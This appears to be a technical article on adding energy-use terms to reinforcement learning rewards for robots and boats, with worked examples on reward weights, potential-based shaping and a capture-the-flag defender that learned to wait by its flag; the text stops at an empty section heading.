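# Adding energy use and other secondary goals to a reinforcement learning reward without losing the main score

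## What it means to add energy use to a learning agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots and underwater vehicles, and programs that play computer games. The designer defines the reward, a number the program receives after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to maximize the sum of these numbers. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on what the program learns, and rewards commonly leave out energy use. A robot that walks well but drains its battery quickly is of limited use, so designers often add low energy use as an auxiliary objective, a secondary goal that is not part of how success at the main task is measured. This is difficult because almost every task requires movement, and a robot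 uses the least energy when it does nothing.

### A robot told to walk at a set speed

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a small four-legged robot to walk at a target speed. The *agent* in their experiment is the robot's controller. At each time step it receives the *state*, here 30 numbers: the positions and speeds of twelve joints, the roll and pitch of the body, and four readings that show which feet touch the ground. It responds with an *action*, a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and a simple feedback controller converts these targets into torques, the twisting forces that the motors apply. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, in this case a small neural network. A simulator then works out how the robot moves and returns the next state together with a *reward*:

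reward = −(speed error) − 0.04 × (energy use) + (survival bonus)

The speed error is 20 times the gap between the actual and the target forward speed, plus smaller terms for drifting sideways and turning. The survival bonus is 20 times the target speed, or 7.5 at a target of 0.375 metres per second. A robot that stands still has a speed error of 7.5, which cancels the bonus and leaves a reward of zero. A robot that walks at the right speed keeps the bonus, minus its energy term. Walking earns a higher reward than standing still as long as the energy term stays below 7.5. If the designer raised the multiplier on energy far enough, standing still would become the best policy.

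An *episode* is one run from start to finish. It ends after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the robot falls. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, 100 steps is two seconds, so penalties that build up over minutes have little effect on the return.

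In training, the agent runs many episodes, and actions that led to better returns than expected become more likely. Fu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, and needed 1.5 billion time steps, or roughly a day on a desktop computer. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel and cut the training time for walking on flat ground to under four minutes. The robot in these experiments learns in simulation and only afterwards walks on real ground, which matters for how energy is counted.

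### The task score is a separate number

Training maximizes the return, which may not be what the designer wants to know. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, trained a full-size humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Their standard reward combined tracking accuracy with penalties for breaking physical limits, for effort and for abrupt control signals. They judged the result differently, counting an attempt as a success only if, in every frame, the robot's height stayed within 20 centimetres of the recording, its heading within half a radian and each tracked body part within 50 centimetres. This measure, which does not include effort, is a *task score*. A reward with extra terms chosen by the designer is a *shaped reward*.

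When the team dropped the penalties for effort and abruptness, the success rate on unseen movements rose from 98.18 to 99.46 percent, which removed about two thirds of the failures. But the average change between successive actions nearly tripled, from 0.54 to 1.46 on the team's measure, and they considered the policy unfit for a real robot. Comparing training returns would not have revealed this trade-off, because the two policies were earning different rewards. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes a simple safeguard. At every step, the software records both the altered reward, which the agent learns from, and the original reward, which the researchers use to compute the score.

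### Why accuracy alone wastes energy

An agent rewarded only for accuracy tends to run its motors hard. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this in simulated underwater vehicles. Under such a policy, a vehicle with eight thrusters drew 1,612 watts on average while it moved to a set position and held it. A second policy, subject to a power limit, drew 1,103 watts, nearly a third less, and also succeeded in every trial.

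Control theory explains why an agent can favor full force when actions cost nothing. Suppose an action a can take any value from −1 to 1, and its effect on future reward is k × a, where k depends on the state. Without a cost on action, the best choice is 1 whenever k is above zero and −1 whenever k is below it. Even a slight error in position then calls for full force, which reverses as soon as k changes sign. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) describes how a cost on action changes the best choice. If the cost equals the size of a, the best action is zero while k lies between −1 and 1, and full force beyond that. If the cost is a², the best action is k/2 up to the limits, so the force is small when k is small.

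The derivation assumes a system without randomness whose motion responds in proportion to the action, but the behaviour also occurs in practice. Seyde and colleagues trained agents on standard simulated tasks and found that policies allowed to choose any value mostly chose the extremes. Policies restricted to the extremes did about as well on most tasks.

Other causes contribute too. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning exploits high-frequency control signals to gain task reward. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) attributes oscillation to policies that overreact to tiny changes in the state, and notes that this oscillation wears out components.

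### Measuring energy use

A robot's actual energy use depends on its electronics, and Fu and colleagues note that they could not measure it directly. Designers therefore choose a proxy. In the formulas below, τ is the torque at a joint, ω is the joint's speed, and Σ is a sum over all joints.

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of absolute torques, Σ|τ|, to measure energy use. The current through a motor is proportional to its torque, so this sum follows the load on the battery even when a robot holds a crouch and its motors produce torque without turning. It ignores how fast the joints move. It also ignores differences between motors and gears, which change how much current a given torque requires.

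Mechanical power, Σ|τω|, accounts for speed and is measured in watts, but it is zero for a robot holding a crouch, even though the motors are using energy. Torque and mechanical power can also move in opposite directions. In *PhySA* (2026), a study of humanoid locomotion, a new training method raised torque by 6 percent over the baseline but lowered mechanical power by 43 percent, because the joints moved more slowly. Total work per episode fell by only 13 percent, because episodes lasted 57 percent longer. A designer therefore has to decide whether to count energy per second, per episode or per metre travelled.

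The absolute value in that formula keeps the policy from earning a bonus for braking. When a motor brakes, torque and speed point in opposite directions, so their product is negative. If one joint brakes at −30 watts while another drives at 10, the plain sum is −20, and subtracting this negative cost raises the reward. On a real robot on level ground, such bonuses cannot accumulate, because braking takes back energy that the motors supplied earlier. A simulator, however, only approximates the contact between foot and floor, and its errors can push the robot with energy that the motors never supplied. A policy could learn to provoke these pushes and brake against them to collect the reward. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the absolute value for this reason.

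Papers differ in how they would treat the −20. Agarwal and colleagues take the absolute value of the robot's total, which gives a cost of 20. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) takes it joint by joint, which gives 40. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) counts only driving, which would give 10, on the grounds that motors in current four-legged robots typically waste braking energy as heat. That isn't true of every robot. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, and used a power balance in which braking energy returns to the supply. For the Go2, the signed sum matches the physics more closely, but it leaves the simulator loophole open.

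Electrical power is the most faithful measure where a good model of the motors exists. The balance that Ségas and colleagues fitted is, in simplified form,

P = P(idle) + Σkτ² + Στω

where P(idle) is the draw of the resting robot, kτ² is the heat in the motor windings and τω is the mechanical power. For underwater thrusters, Wang and colleagues used a curve fitted to the manufacturer's data, in which power grows with thrust to the power of about 1.6. Doubling the thrust then roughly triples the power.

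Such models can still leave out some of the power a robot uses. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) models the power of wheels and propellers but not of the steering servos and other electronics. If a robot draws a lot of power when idle, the percentage saved on movement can also overstate the saving in total consumption. Arm, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments*, cut the power their robot needed for walking to 23.4 watts, 23 percent less than a baseline policy. The same robot draws 77 watts on standby, so total consumption fell by about 6.5 percent.

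A sum over joints also doesn't show which joints carry the most load. Ségas and colleagues put five kilograms on a Go2. Under a conventionally trained policy, the robot shut down after 19 minutes because a motor overheated, long before the battery was empty. Under a policy they trained to keep the hottest motors cool, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out.

Two simpler measures use only the control signal. The size of the action, ‖a‖, needs no model of the robot. It assumes that commands of equal size use equal energy, which is wrong for a machine with both wheels and propellers. For many legged robots, it hardly measures effort. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024), for example, an action of zero commands the joints to hold their normal position, and holding the body up takes torque.

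The change of action, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², compares each command with the one before. It measures jitter, which causes wear, but it is zero for a thruster running constantly at full power. Penalising change too strongly can also hurt performance on the task. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) increase the penalty gradually, so that the agent learns the rewarding behaviour before the penalty becomes strong. A policy may learn to exploit whatever the chosen measure omits.

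### What "positive" can mean

Designers who add an energy term usually want assurance that the agent will still do its job. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, hypothesize that an agent can learn to conserve energy while training still yields "consistently positive scoring policies". "Positive" is ambiguous here, and its possible meanings imply very different requirements for the agent.

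An agent's goal can refer to the training reward at each step. *Legged robot config*, a documentation page for the walking-robot training package LeggedGym-Ex, lists a setting called "only_positive_rewards", which is on by default. A positive reward at every step doesn't show that the robot is succeeding. Under the reward that Agarwal and colleagues used, a robot that is told to walk straight ahead but stands still gets zero for following the command and 1 for surviving at each step.

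It can also mean the average task score. Kliem and Dasgupta define a policy's score this way, as the expected number of game points. An average above zero can still include serious failures. For example, nine episodes at +5 and one at −20 average +2.5.

The strictest reading is that the task score must be above zero in every episode, and the word "consistently" seems to support it. Checking this requires looking at individual episodes. Wang and colleagues report both average returns and success rates for holding position. Two of their accuracy-only policies, on different vehicles, had almost the same average return (184.4 and 184.0), but one succeeded in 80 percent of episodes and the other in 71 percent.

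Where zero lies matters for either reading of the task score. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* uses a cyber-defence task in which the possible rewards are 0, −0.1, −1 and −10, so even a perfect defender never scores above zero. In a game where points won offset points lost, a score of zero means that the two are equal.

### Four views on combining the goals

Fu and colleagues weight energy use by a fixed number and subtract it from the task reward. Wang and colleagues treat energy as a constraint, so the policy maximizes the task reward while staying within a limit in watts. A designer can also do the reverse and minimize energy while keeping the task score above a minimum. Mahankali and colleagues put the task strictly first and look for the lowest energy use among the policies that perform it best. Peri and colleagues describe a multi-objective approach, in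 which each goal keeps its own reward and a designer can compare the resulting policies before deciding how much each goal should count.

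## A capture-the-flag experiment that rewarded saving energy

In November 2023, Kliem and Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory published a test of their hypothesis about saving energy, using a simulated game of capture the flag between two robot boats. The study is small and the simulator has since changed, but the rewards are simple enough to check by hand, and they show how a modest bonus for low effort can compete with the points that decide a game.

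### The game and its points

The field measures 160 by 80 metres, with a square zone for each side. One boat attacks and the other defends. The attacker grabs the defender's flag by coming within 10 metres of it, and captures it by carrying it home. The defender can tag the attacker by coming within 10 metres while both are in the defender's zone. A tag made after the grab, called a retrieval tag, returns the flag but earns less than a tag made before the grab.

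| Event | Game points for the defender | Training reward for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early tag, before the attacker has the flag | +2 | +100 |
| Retrieval tag, after the grab | +1 | +50 |
| Attacker grabs the flag | −1 | none listed |
| Attacker captures the flag | −2 | none listed |

Kliem and Dasgupta multiplied game points by 50 to get training rewards, but their appendix lists grabs and captures only as rewards for the attacker. The defender earns rewards for tags and loses 100 for leaving the field, but it loses nothing when the attacker takes its flag, although the game score subtracts points for this. The appendix also gives event counts and scores for 32 policies saved during training. For 31 of them, the score exactly matches the one calculated from the event counts and the points in the table, after subtracting one more point each time the defender is tagged or leaves the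 field.

Only the defender learned, while its opponents followed fixed rules at two levels of skill. The easy attacker shuttled along a set path between its base and the defender's flag, ignoring the defender. The hard attacker steered as if the flag attracted it and the defender repelled it, so it swerved away when the defending boat tried to tag it.

Kliem and Dasgupta trained the defender with PPO, using a small network with two layers of 64 units and a discount factor of 0.99. Each run took at least 600,000 steps, or about 16 hours. Tags are rare, so a defender that learns from game events alone gets little feedback. Most of the study therefore concerned shaped rewards, which give feedback between those events. One rises as the defender closes in on the attacker, and another falls as the defender nears the edge of the field. These were meant to help the defender learn the game faster,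 while the energy term was meant to save energy, which earns no points in the game.

### What the energy term rewards

At every step, the term adds one of three amounts to the defender's reward:

- 0.5 if the boat was stopped and stays stopped
- 0.4 if it repeats any other action, such as holding its speed and course
- −0.5 if it changes its action, by turning or by changing speed

The paper is inconsistent about the last amount. The formula subtracts a constant that Kliem and Dasgupta describe as positive, but they list its value as −0.5. Subtracting −0.5 would give the boat a bonus for every change of action, as large as the bonus for staying stopped. The minus sign is probably a mistake, because their text describes a negative reward for turns and speed changes, and the trained defender mostly stood still.

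The 2023 term measures energy crudely. It gives 0.5 for resting and 0.4 for cruising, whatever the speed. *Clarity-Driven Adaptive Mission Planning for a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Govindarajan, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) models a real boat whose electronics draw 10 watts and whose motor draws 83 times the cube of its speed in metres per second. That boat draws about 1,040 watts at its top speed of 2.315 metres per second, roughly a hundred times what it draws at rest, and about 140 watts at half that speed. The boats in the game are different, but drag makes power climb steeply with speed for any boat of this kind. The 2023 term also penalizes a boat by the same 0.5 for slowing from full speed to half speed as for speeding up, although slowing down would save most of the power.

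The reward has another gap if the headings in the action set are relative to the boat's current direction, as the paper's description suggests. A boat that keeps choosing the same turn would then be repeating its action, so it would receive 0.4 per step for going in circles.

### What standing still is worth

Half a point per step looks tiny beside 100 for a tag. But the boat collects it at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the total for standing still forever is

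0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

This equals the reward for one immediate retrieval tag, or half the reward for an immediate early tag. Games end, so 50 is an upper limit, but a stationary boat collects 95 percent of it within 300 steps. An early tag 69 steps away is also worth only 50 after discounting.

A stationary defender can still tag an attacker that comes within range, so it can earn the energy bonus without giving up every tag. Chasing an attacker on a straight course earns only 0.1 less per step than waiting. Steering loses more, because each change of action earns −0.5 instead of the 0.5 for waiting.

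Suppose the defender has to change course at every step to catch a dodging attacker, and that waiting would bring no tag. A chase of n steps loses 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) in energy rewards, and the tag at the end adds 100 × 0.99ⁿ. The two are equal at about 69 steps, and any longer chase lowers the return. If the defender changes course only once every ten steps, the limit is about 180 steps. If waiting would bring a retrieval tag at the same moment, the limit for a defender that changes course at every step is about 40 steps. Based on the reported training speed, with the simulator running at four times real time, a step is at most about 0.4 seconds of game time, so 40 steps is around 15 seconds.

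The term therefore discourages exactly the kind of movement that a dodging opponent demands. Unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best.

### The defender parks by its flag

The energy term made little difference against the easy attacker. That attacker always takes the same path, so the best defence is to stop on the path and wait. Nearly all the shaped rewards led to this behaviour anyway.

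The energy term had a clear effect against the hard attacker. The defender trained with it chose the stop action very often and the other actions seldom, while most of the defenders trained without it rarely stopped. The defender trained with the energy term scored about 50 to 60 percent lower than those trained with the other shaped rewards.

Kliem and Dasgupta found from the boats' tracks that the defender stayed very close to its own flag. The attacker steered around it and grabbed the flag, and the defender, barely moving, tagged the attacker on the way out. They present this as a clever use of position, and in a sense it is, because the defender gets the flag back while the attacker does most of the travelling.

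In game points, though, the exchange gains the defender nothing, because the grab costs one point and the retrieval tag earns one back. An early tag would have earned two. The appendix shows the effect over a whole game for defenders trained without an energy term. One made 11 early tags, allowed no grabs and scored 22. Another made three early tags and allowed seven grabs, and although it recovered its flag each time with a retrieval tag, it scored only 6.

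A defender that made only retrieval tags would finish every game with a score of zero. The energy-saving defender kept 40 to 50 percent of a positive score, so it must also have made some early tags.

The training reward helps to explain why the defender settled for so many late tags. If the appendix gives the defender's reward in full, a grab followed by a retrieval tag earned it +50 in training but zero in the game. Waiting for the attacker to leave therefore earned half as much as an early tag, plus the energy bonus. The energy term encouraged the defender to stand still, and without a penalty for grabs, the training reward overstated the value of doing so.

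### Did performance hold up?

Kliem and Dasgupta concluded that a shaped reward can control energy use "without significantly degrading the player's performance". That seems inconsistent with a score that fell by half or more. Earlier in the paper, a smaller drop of about 20 percent against the hard attacker had led them to retune the other shaped rewards.

The hypothesis also changed between its first statement and its evaluation. It was first that scores would be consistently positive, and later that performance would not diminish significantly. A policy can meet one of these standards and fail the other. For example, a defender whose average falls from 25 to 12 still has a positive average but has lost about half its points.

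The test they set was weaker than either version. They defined success as the agent choosing low-energy actions more often than high-energy ones. This criterion ignores the score, so a boat that never left its base would pass. It also does not measure energy. They counted how often the defender chose each action, but those counts are a poor guide to consumption because cruising at full speed can draw a hundred times as much power as resting. The counts are also close to what the reward term encourages. The defender was trained to repeat its actions and did so, which shows that the training worked but not how much energy a real boat would have saved.

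The stop action could also become more common for other reasons. Some defenders trained with the boundary term, which penalizes being near the edge of the field, stopped more often and played poorly against the hard attacker.

Kliem and Dasgupta repeated the work with a second algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, which learns to estimate the return of each available action and picks the highest. Adding the energy term to several of the other rewards again made defenders stop and hold course more often, so the effect on behaviour does not depend on PPO. But the DQN defenders also seem far from scoring consistently above zero. The appendix lists 32 scores for defenders trained and tested against the hard attacker without any energy term, saved every 50,000 steps, and only two are above zero. One defender scored 20 after 100,000 steps and −11 after another 50,000, so training had not yet produced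 a stable score for an energy term to preserve.

The energy-saving defender still found a workable way to protect its flag with little movement, which might be worthwhile for a boat on a long patrol even at half the score. Kliem and Dasgupta note that other settings of the energy term make the defender less stationary and raise its score, but also use more energy. The 50 to 60 percent loss therefore applies to only one setting. The experiment supports the claim that a shaped reward can shift behaviour towards lower effort, but it does not establish that this is possible with only a small loss of score, because they did not report how much score each setting loses for the energy it saves.

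### From the simulator to real boats

Kliem and Dasgupta also co-wrote *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024), which describes 22 games played on the water in October 2023 with two boats on each side. Teams that followed hand-written rules averaged 8 points a game, compared with less than 1 for teams trained by reinforcement learning. The trained boats tended to stay near the borders or their own flag.

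Beason and colleagues mention no energy term in these boats' rewards. They attribute the passivity to training in which the boats rarely reached the opponent's flag and so had little reason to take risks. A parked boat, then, has not necessarily learned to save energy. The 2023 simulations give better evidence of the energy term's effect, because most defenders trained without it against the same hard attacker kept moving. Still, agents in this game seem to need little incentive to stay at home.

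The default rewards they list also differ from those in the 2023 appendix. A team now loses 50 when the opponent grabs its flag and 100 when the opponent captures it. The teams in the trial trained with modified versions of these rewards. Under the defaults, a grab followed by a retrieval tag adds up to zero in training, as it does in the game, so a defender would have less reason to let the attacker through.

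Standing still also takes more energy on real water, because a boat has to run its motors to hold its place against wind or current. The action that uses the least energy in the simulator can therefore use energy continuously at sea. In the 2023 trial, strong winds and rough seas pushed several of the boats running learned policies off the field. *Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later games on the Charles River in Boston, the current did the same to a boat travelling along the edge.

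The game later became an open competition with three boats a side, and *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off between winning and safety. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule change that stops a boat from making another tag during a cooldown after each one, set at 30 seconds in the experiments. The cooldown is meant to prevent agents from guarding the flag constantly with one tag after another, which is close to what the energy-saving defender did. It would probably not have stopped that defender, because a lone attacker has to drive home after a tag before it can try again. At the simulator's top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a boat covers only 45 metres in 30 seconds, so the cooldown would probably end before the attacker returned. The rule matters more when two attackers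 arrive together.

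## Weighting energy inside the reward

The most direct way to make an agent save energy is to multiply its energy use by a fixed number and subtract the result from the task reward:

reward = task − λ × energy

The number λ is the *energy weight*. The capture-the-flag term worked in a similar way, with rough bonuses in place of measured energy.

The formula changes only the reward, so it works with any training algorithm. The designer chooses a single value, λ, which is the number of task points worth giving up to save one unit of energy. The best policy under this reward never uses more energy than it needs to reach its task score, because a policy that reached the same score with less energy would have a higher return.

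Raising λ also moves the best policy in a predictable direction. Suppose policy A is best at one weight and policy B at a larger one. At the smaller weight, A's return is at least as high as B's, and at the larger weight, B's is at least as high as A's. Adding the two inequalities gives

(larger λ − smaller λ) × (energy of A − energy of B) ≥ 0

so B uses no more energy than A. It follows from the first inequality that B also scores no higher on the task. A designer can therefore start with a small weight and raise it until the loss of score becomes unacceptable.

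### One weight, three gaits

Fu and colleagues' work is strong evidence that a fixed weight can produce good behaviour. They trained separate policies for three target speeds, all with an energy weight of 0.04, and no part of the reward described how the legs should move. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot after another. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. At 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet in the air for about half of each stride. Adjusted for leg length, these speeds are close to those at which sheep use the corresponding gaits. The same gaits appeared when the team ran the policies on a real robot.

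In simulation, the learned policies used 65 percent less energy per metre than a hand-designed controller when walking, 47 percent less when trotting and 3 percent less when bouncing. This comparison favours the learned policies, because the hand-designed controller swings its feet along a preset path chosen without regard to energy. Policies trained without the energy term are a more informative comparison. They tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency, which could burn out a real robot's motors. With the energy term, torque, joint speed and foot slip also fell during training, although the reward did not include them.

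The energy term conflicts little with this task, because a robot can hold a given speed in many ways and the term mainly selects among them. The conflict was still visible early in training, when the robot learned to stand still, at about round 500 of 15,000, before it began to move forward.

The gaits also depended on the terrain and the training method. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly uneven ground, and when they used flat ground, all ten attempts ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. A single policy trained for every speed at once learned only to walk and trot, so it trotted at high speeds, where bouncing takes less energy. To get all three gaits into one policy, the team first had it imitate the three separate policies.

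### Why a harmless reward cannot save energy

An energy term can change which policy is best, and designers might prefer an extra reward that never does. Ng, Harada and Russell described such a reward in 1999, in a result that Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, summarize. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more desirable states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

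γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the best policy unchanged.

To prove this, add up the discounted extra rewards for an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps, only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain:

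γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. In a task that ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero, because otherwise a policy could gain by ending in a state with a high potential.

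Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some tasks. For example, without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero around any loop of states. If another extra reward adds up to more than zero around a loop, an agent can keep collecting it by repeating the loop.

A battery meter shows what the theorem means for energy. Suppose the state includes a reading of all the energy used so far, and the potential is minus that reading. With γ = 0.99, an action that uses one unit of energy costs the agent 0.99 straight away. But the same formula pays back 0.01 at every later step, and the discounted value of these payments is

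0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.99

The agent gets the whole charge back, so it has no lasting reason to save energy.

Potential-based shaping can still affect energy use. When several policies tie for best, it can influence which one training produces. Training also often doesn't reach the best policy, so a different reward can produce a different policy.

Harutyunyan and colleagues show the effect on training with a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll backwards to gather speed. The agent loses one point per step. In the first fifth of 100 training episodes, agents without shaping averaged −785, while agents with a potential that rises towards the goal averaged −379. In the last fifth, the unshaped agents did better, averaging −185 against −290, because this potential discourages the car from backing up. In theory both would eventually reach the same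 best policy, but 100 episodes were too few for their scores to converge.

A designer who wants the best policy itself to use less energy needs a reward term that changes how policies rank, and so has to give up the guarantee.

### H-EARS combines a potential with an energy cost

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, put both kinds of term into one reward, in a method called H-EARS:

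reward = task + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ × (action cost)

The potential rises with progress on the task and falls with the robot's mechanical energy (the energy of its motion and height). The action cost is half the sum of the squared actions. Liao and colleagues state that the action cost changes the best policy, trading task performance for lower effort, while the potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

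They also explain why the potential alone would miss a common form of waste. If a motor alternates at each step between full force in one direction and full force in the other, the changes in mechanical energy nearly cancel, so the potential barely changes, while the action cost penalizes every push.

The team tested H-EARS with four training algorithms on four simulated tasks, running each combination five times. The average return rose in 12 of the 16 cases. The largest gains came with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. SAC's return rose from 3,157 to 4,183 on a four-legged walker and from 2,520 to 3,354 on a one-legged hopper. Many of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and PPO did slightly worse with H-EARS on two tasks.

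The clearest failure was DDPG, an older algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions. Its return on the four-legged walker fell from 610 to 456. Liao and colleagues argue that the action cost discouraged the large random movements DDPG needs to explore, and that the potential led the walker towards low-energy postures such as a crouch. The return recovered when they set the action cost to zero, which supports the first part of their explanation.

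These experiments provide little evidence about saving energy, because the team reports returns, learning speed and stability but not energy use. A penalty on large actions cannot raise the best attainable task score, so the gains suggest that H-EARS helped training get closer to the best policy, which is a different benefit from saving energy.

A potential can also hurt training, even though it is harmless in theory. In a simulated moon landing, SAC with the potential failed completely when the weight on the action cost was 0.00001, while plain SAC, with neither term, learned the task well. The potential seems to have caused the failure, and a larger weight on the action cost prevented it.

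Liao and colleagues found a similar result with a simulated vehicle on slippery slopes, using potentials built from energy models of varying completeness. With the most complete model, the vehicle skidded less than with a cruder one, but it missed its target speed by an average of 2.5 metres per second, compared with 0.23. They attribute the error to a pull towards slower driving, which has less kinetic energy. Under the theorem, changing the potential does not change the best policy, so if nothing else differed, the pull must have come from imperfect training.

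### Small changes in the weight can change everything

The size of λ determines how the energy term changes the best policy. Suppose a robot can choose among three policies with the task scores and energy use below. The last four columns show the return, task − λ × energy, for different values of λ.

| Policy | Task | Energy | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 2.9 | λ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 10 | −6 | −7 | −29 | **−31** |
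| Walk | 60 | 30 | 42 | **39** | **−27** | −33 |
| Run | 100 | 90 | **46** | 37 | −161 | −179 |

Slowing from a run to a walk loses 40 points and saves 60 units of energy, so it increases the total reward once λ exceeds 40/60, or about 0.67. Stopping loses another 60 points and saves only 20 more units, so it increases the total reward once λ exceeds 3. Running is best when λ is below 0.67, walking between 0.67 and 3, and standing above 3.

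The best policy therefore responds unevenly to the weight. Raising λ from 0.7 to 2.9 more than quadruples it without changing the best policy, but raising it another 7 percent, to 3.1, stops the robot altogether. A designer who tests only a few weights could see steady walking in every test and not know how close the limit is.

The limits also change with the conditions. Suppose the robot reaches hills where walking and running take twice as much energy, while standing takes the same. Walking now uses 60 units, which is 50 more than standing, so standing becomes best once λ exceeds 60/50, or 1.2. A weight of 2, which clearly favoured walking on flat ground, would now favour standing still. The limits also depend on the units. If the designer records energy in kilojoules instead of joules, λ has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect.

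One way to avoid choosing λ is to divide the task reward by the energy. Raj, Perarnau and Gokhale (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Performance-aware Reduction in Power Consumption*, tried this in a data centre, where an agent sets a processor's power limit. They note that a reward of minus power would ignore how much work the processor does. They also rejected progress minus power because, they argued, it does not distinguish high progress at low power from low progress at high power. This is mistaken, because the reward would be larger in the first case.

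Their final reward combines progress per watt with a penalty on the power limit, each with its own scaling factor. They found workable factors by trial and error, and one choice set the penalty to zero, leaving only the ratio. A ratio alone needs no weight because multiplying it by a constant does not change the best policy, but it fixes the trade-off in advance. In the example above, walking earns 2 points per unit of energy, running 1.1 and standing 0, so a robot trained on the ratio learns to walk even when the job requires running.

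### A weight sweep on the Solo12 robot

The three-policy example is deliberately simplified. Real robots can move in many intermediate ways, which can smooth out the jumps. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) trained policies for Solo12, a light four-legged research robot with twelve motors, using different weights on an energy term. This term estimates the power lost to heat in the motors and friction in the joints. They tested the policies in simulation for five seconds at the top commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second.

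| Energy weight | Power (watts) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| Three separate penalties instead | 15.5 | 0.122 |

Each increase in the weight lowers power and raises speed error, as expected from the argument about raising λ. The first savings add little error. Going from a weight of 0 to 1 saves 4 watts and adds 0.013 metres per second of error, or about 0.003 per watt. Going from 4 to 10 adds about 0.021 per watt, roughly seven times as much. Aractingi and colleagues consider weights of 3 to 4 attractive because they cut power by around 40 percent for a moderate loss of accuracy. The speed errors varied widely around these averages, so the small difference in accuracy between 3 and 4 means little.

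The team also reports that training fails at weights above 10, which seems to conflict with the row for 20. A robot standing still would miss its target speed by 1.5 metres per second, so an error of 0.275 means the robot was still moving fast. Perhaps some runs at high weights failed and others did not, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Training should still fail at some weight. The reward for following the speed command has a fixed maximum, while the energy penalty grows in proportion to its weight, so at a large enough weight the penalty for walking will always exceed the reward.

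The last row of the table supports using one physical measure of energy. It comes from policies trained with separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, a common choice in earlier work. A single power term with a weight of 2 gave the same accuracy for 23 percent less power, and Aractingi and colleagues found one weight easier to tune than three. They still had to set weights for other penalties, such as those on foot slip and jerky motion.

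The useful range of weights also does not carry over from one robot to another. Fu and colleagues used 0.04 and the Solo12 team preferred 3 to 4, but the two rewards measure energy differently and score the task on different scales.

### Raising the weight during training

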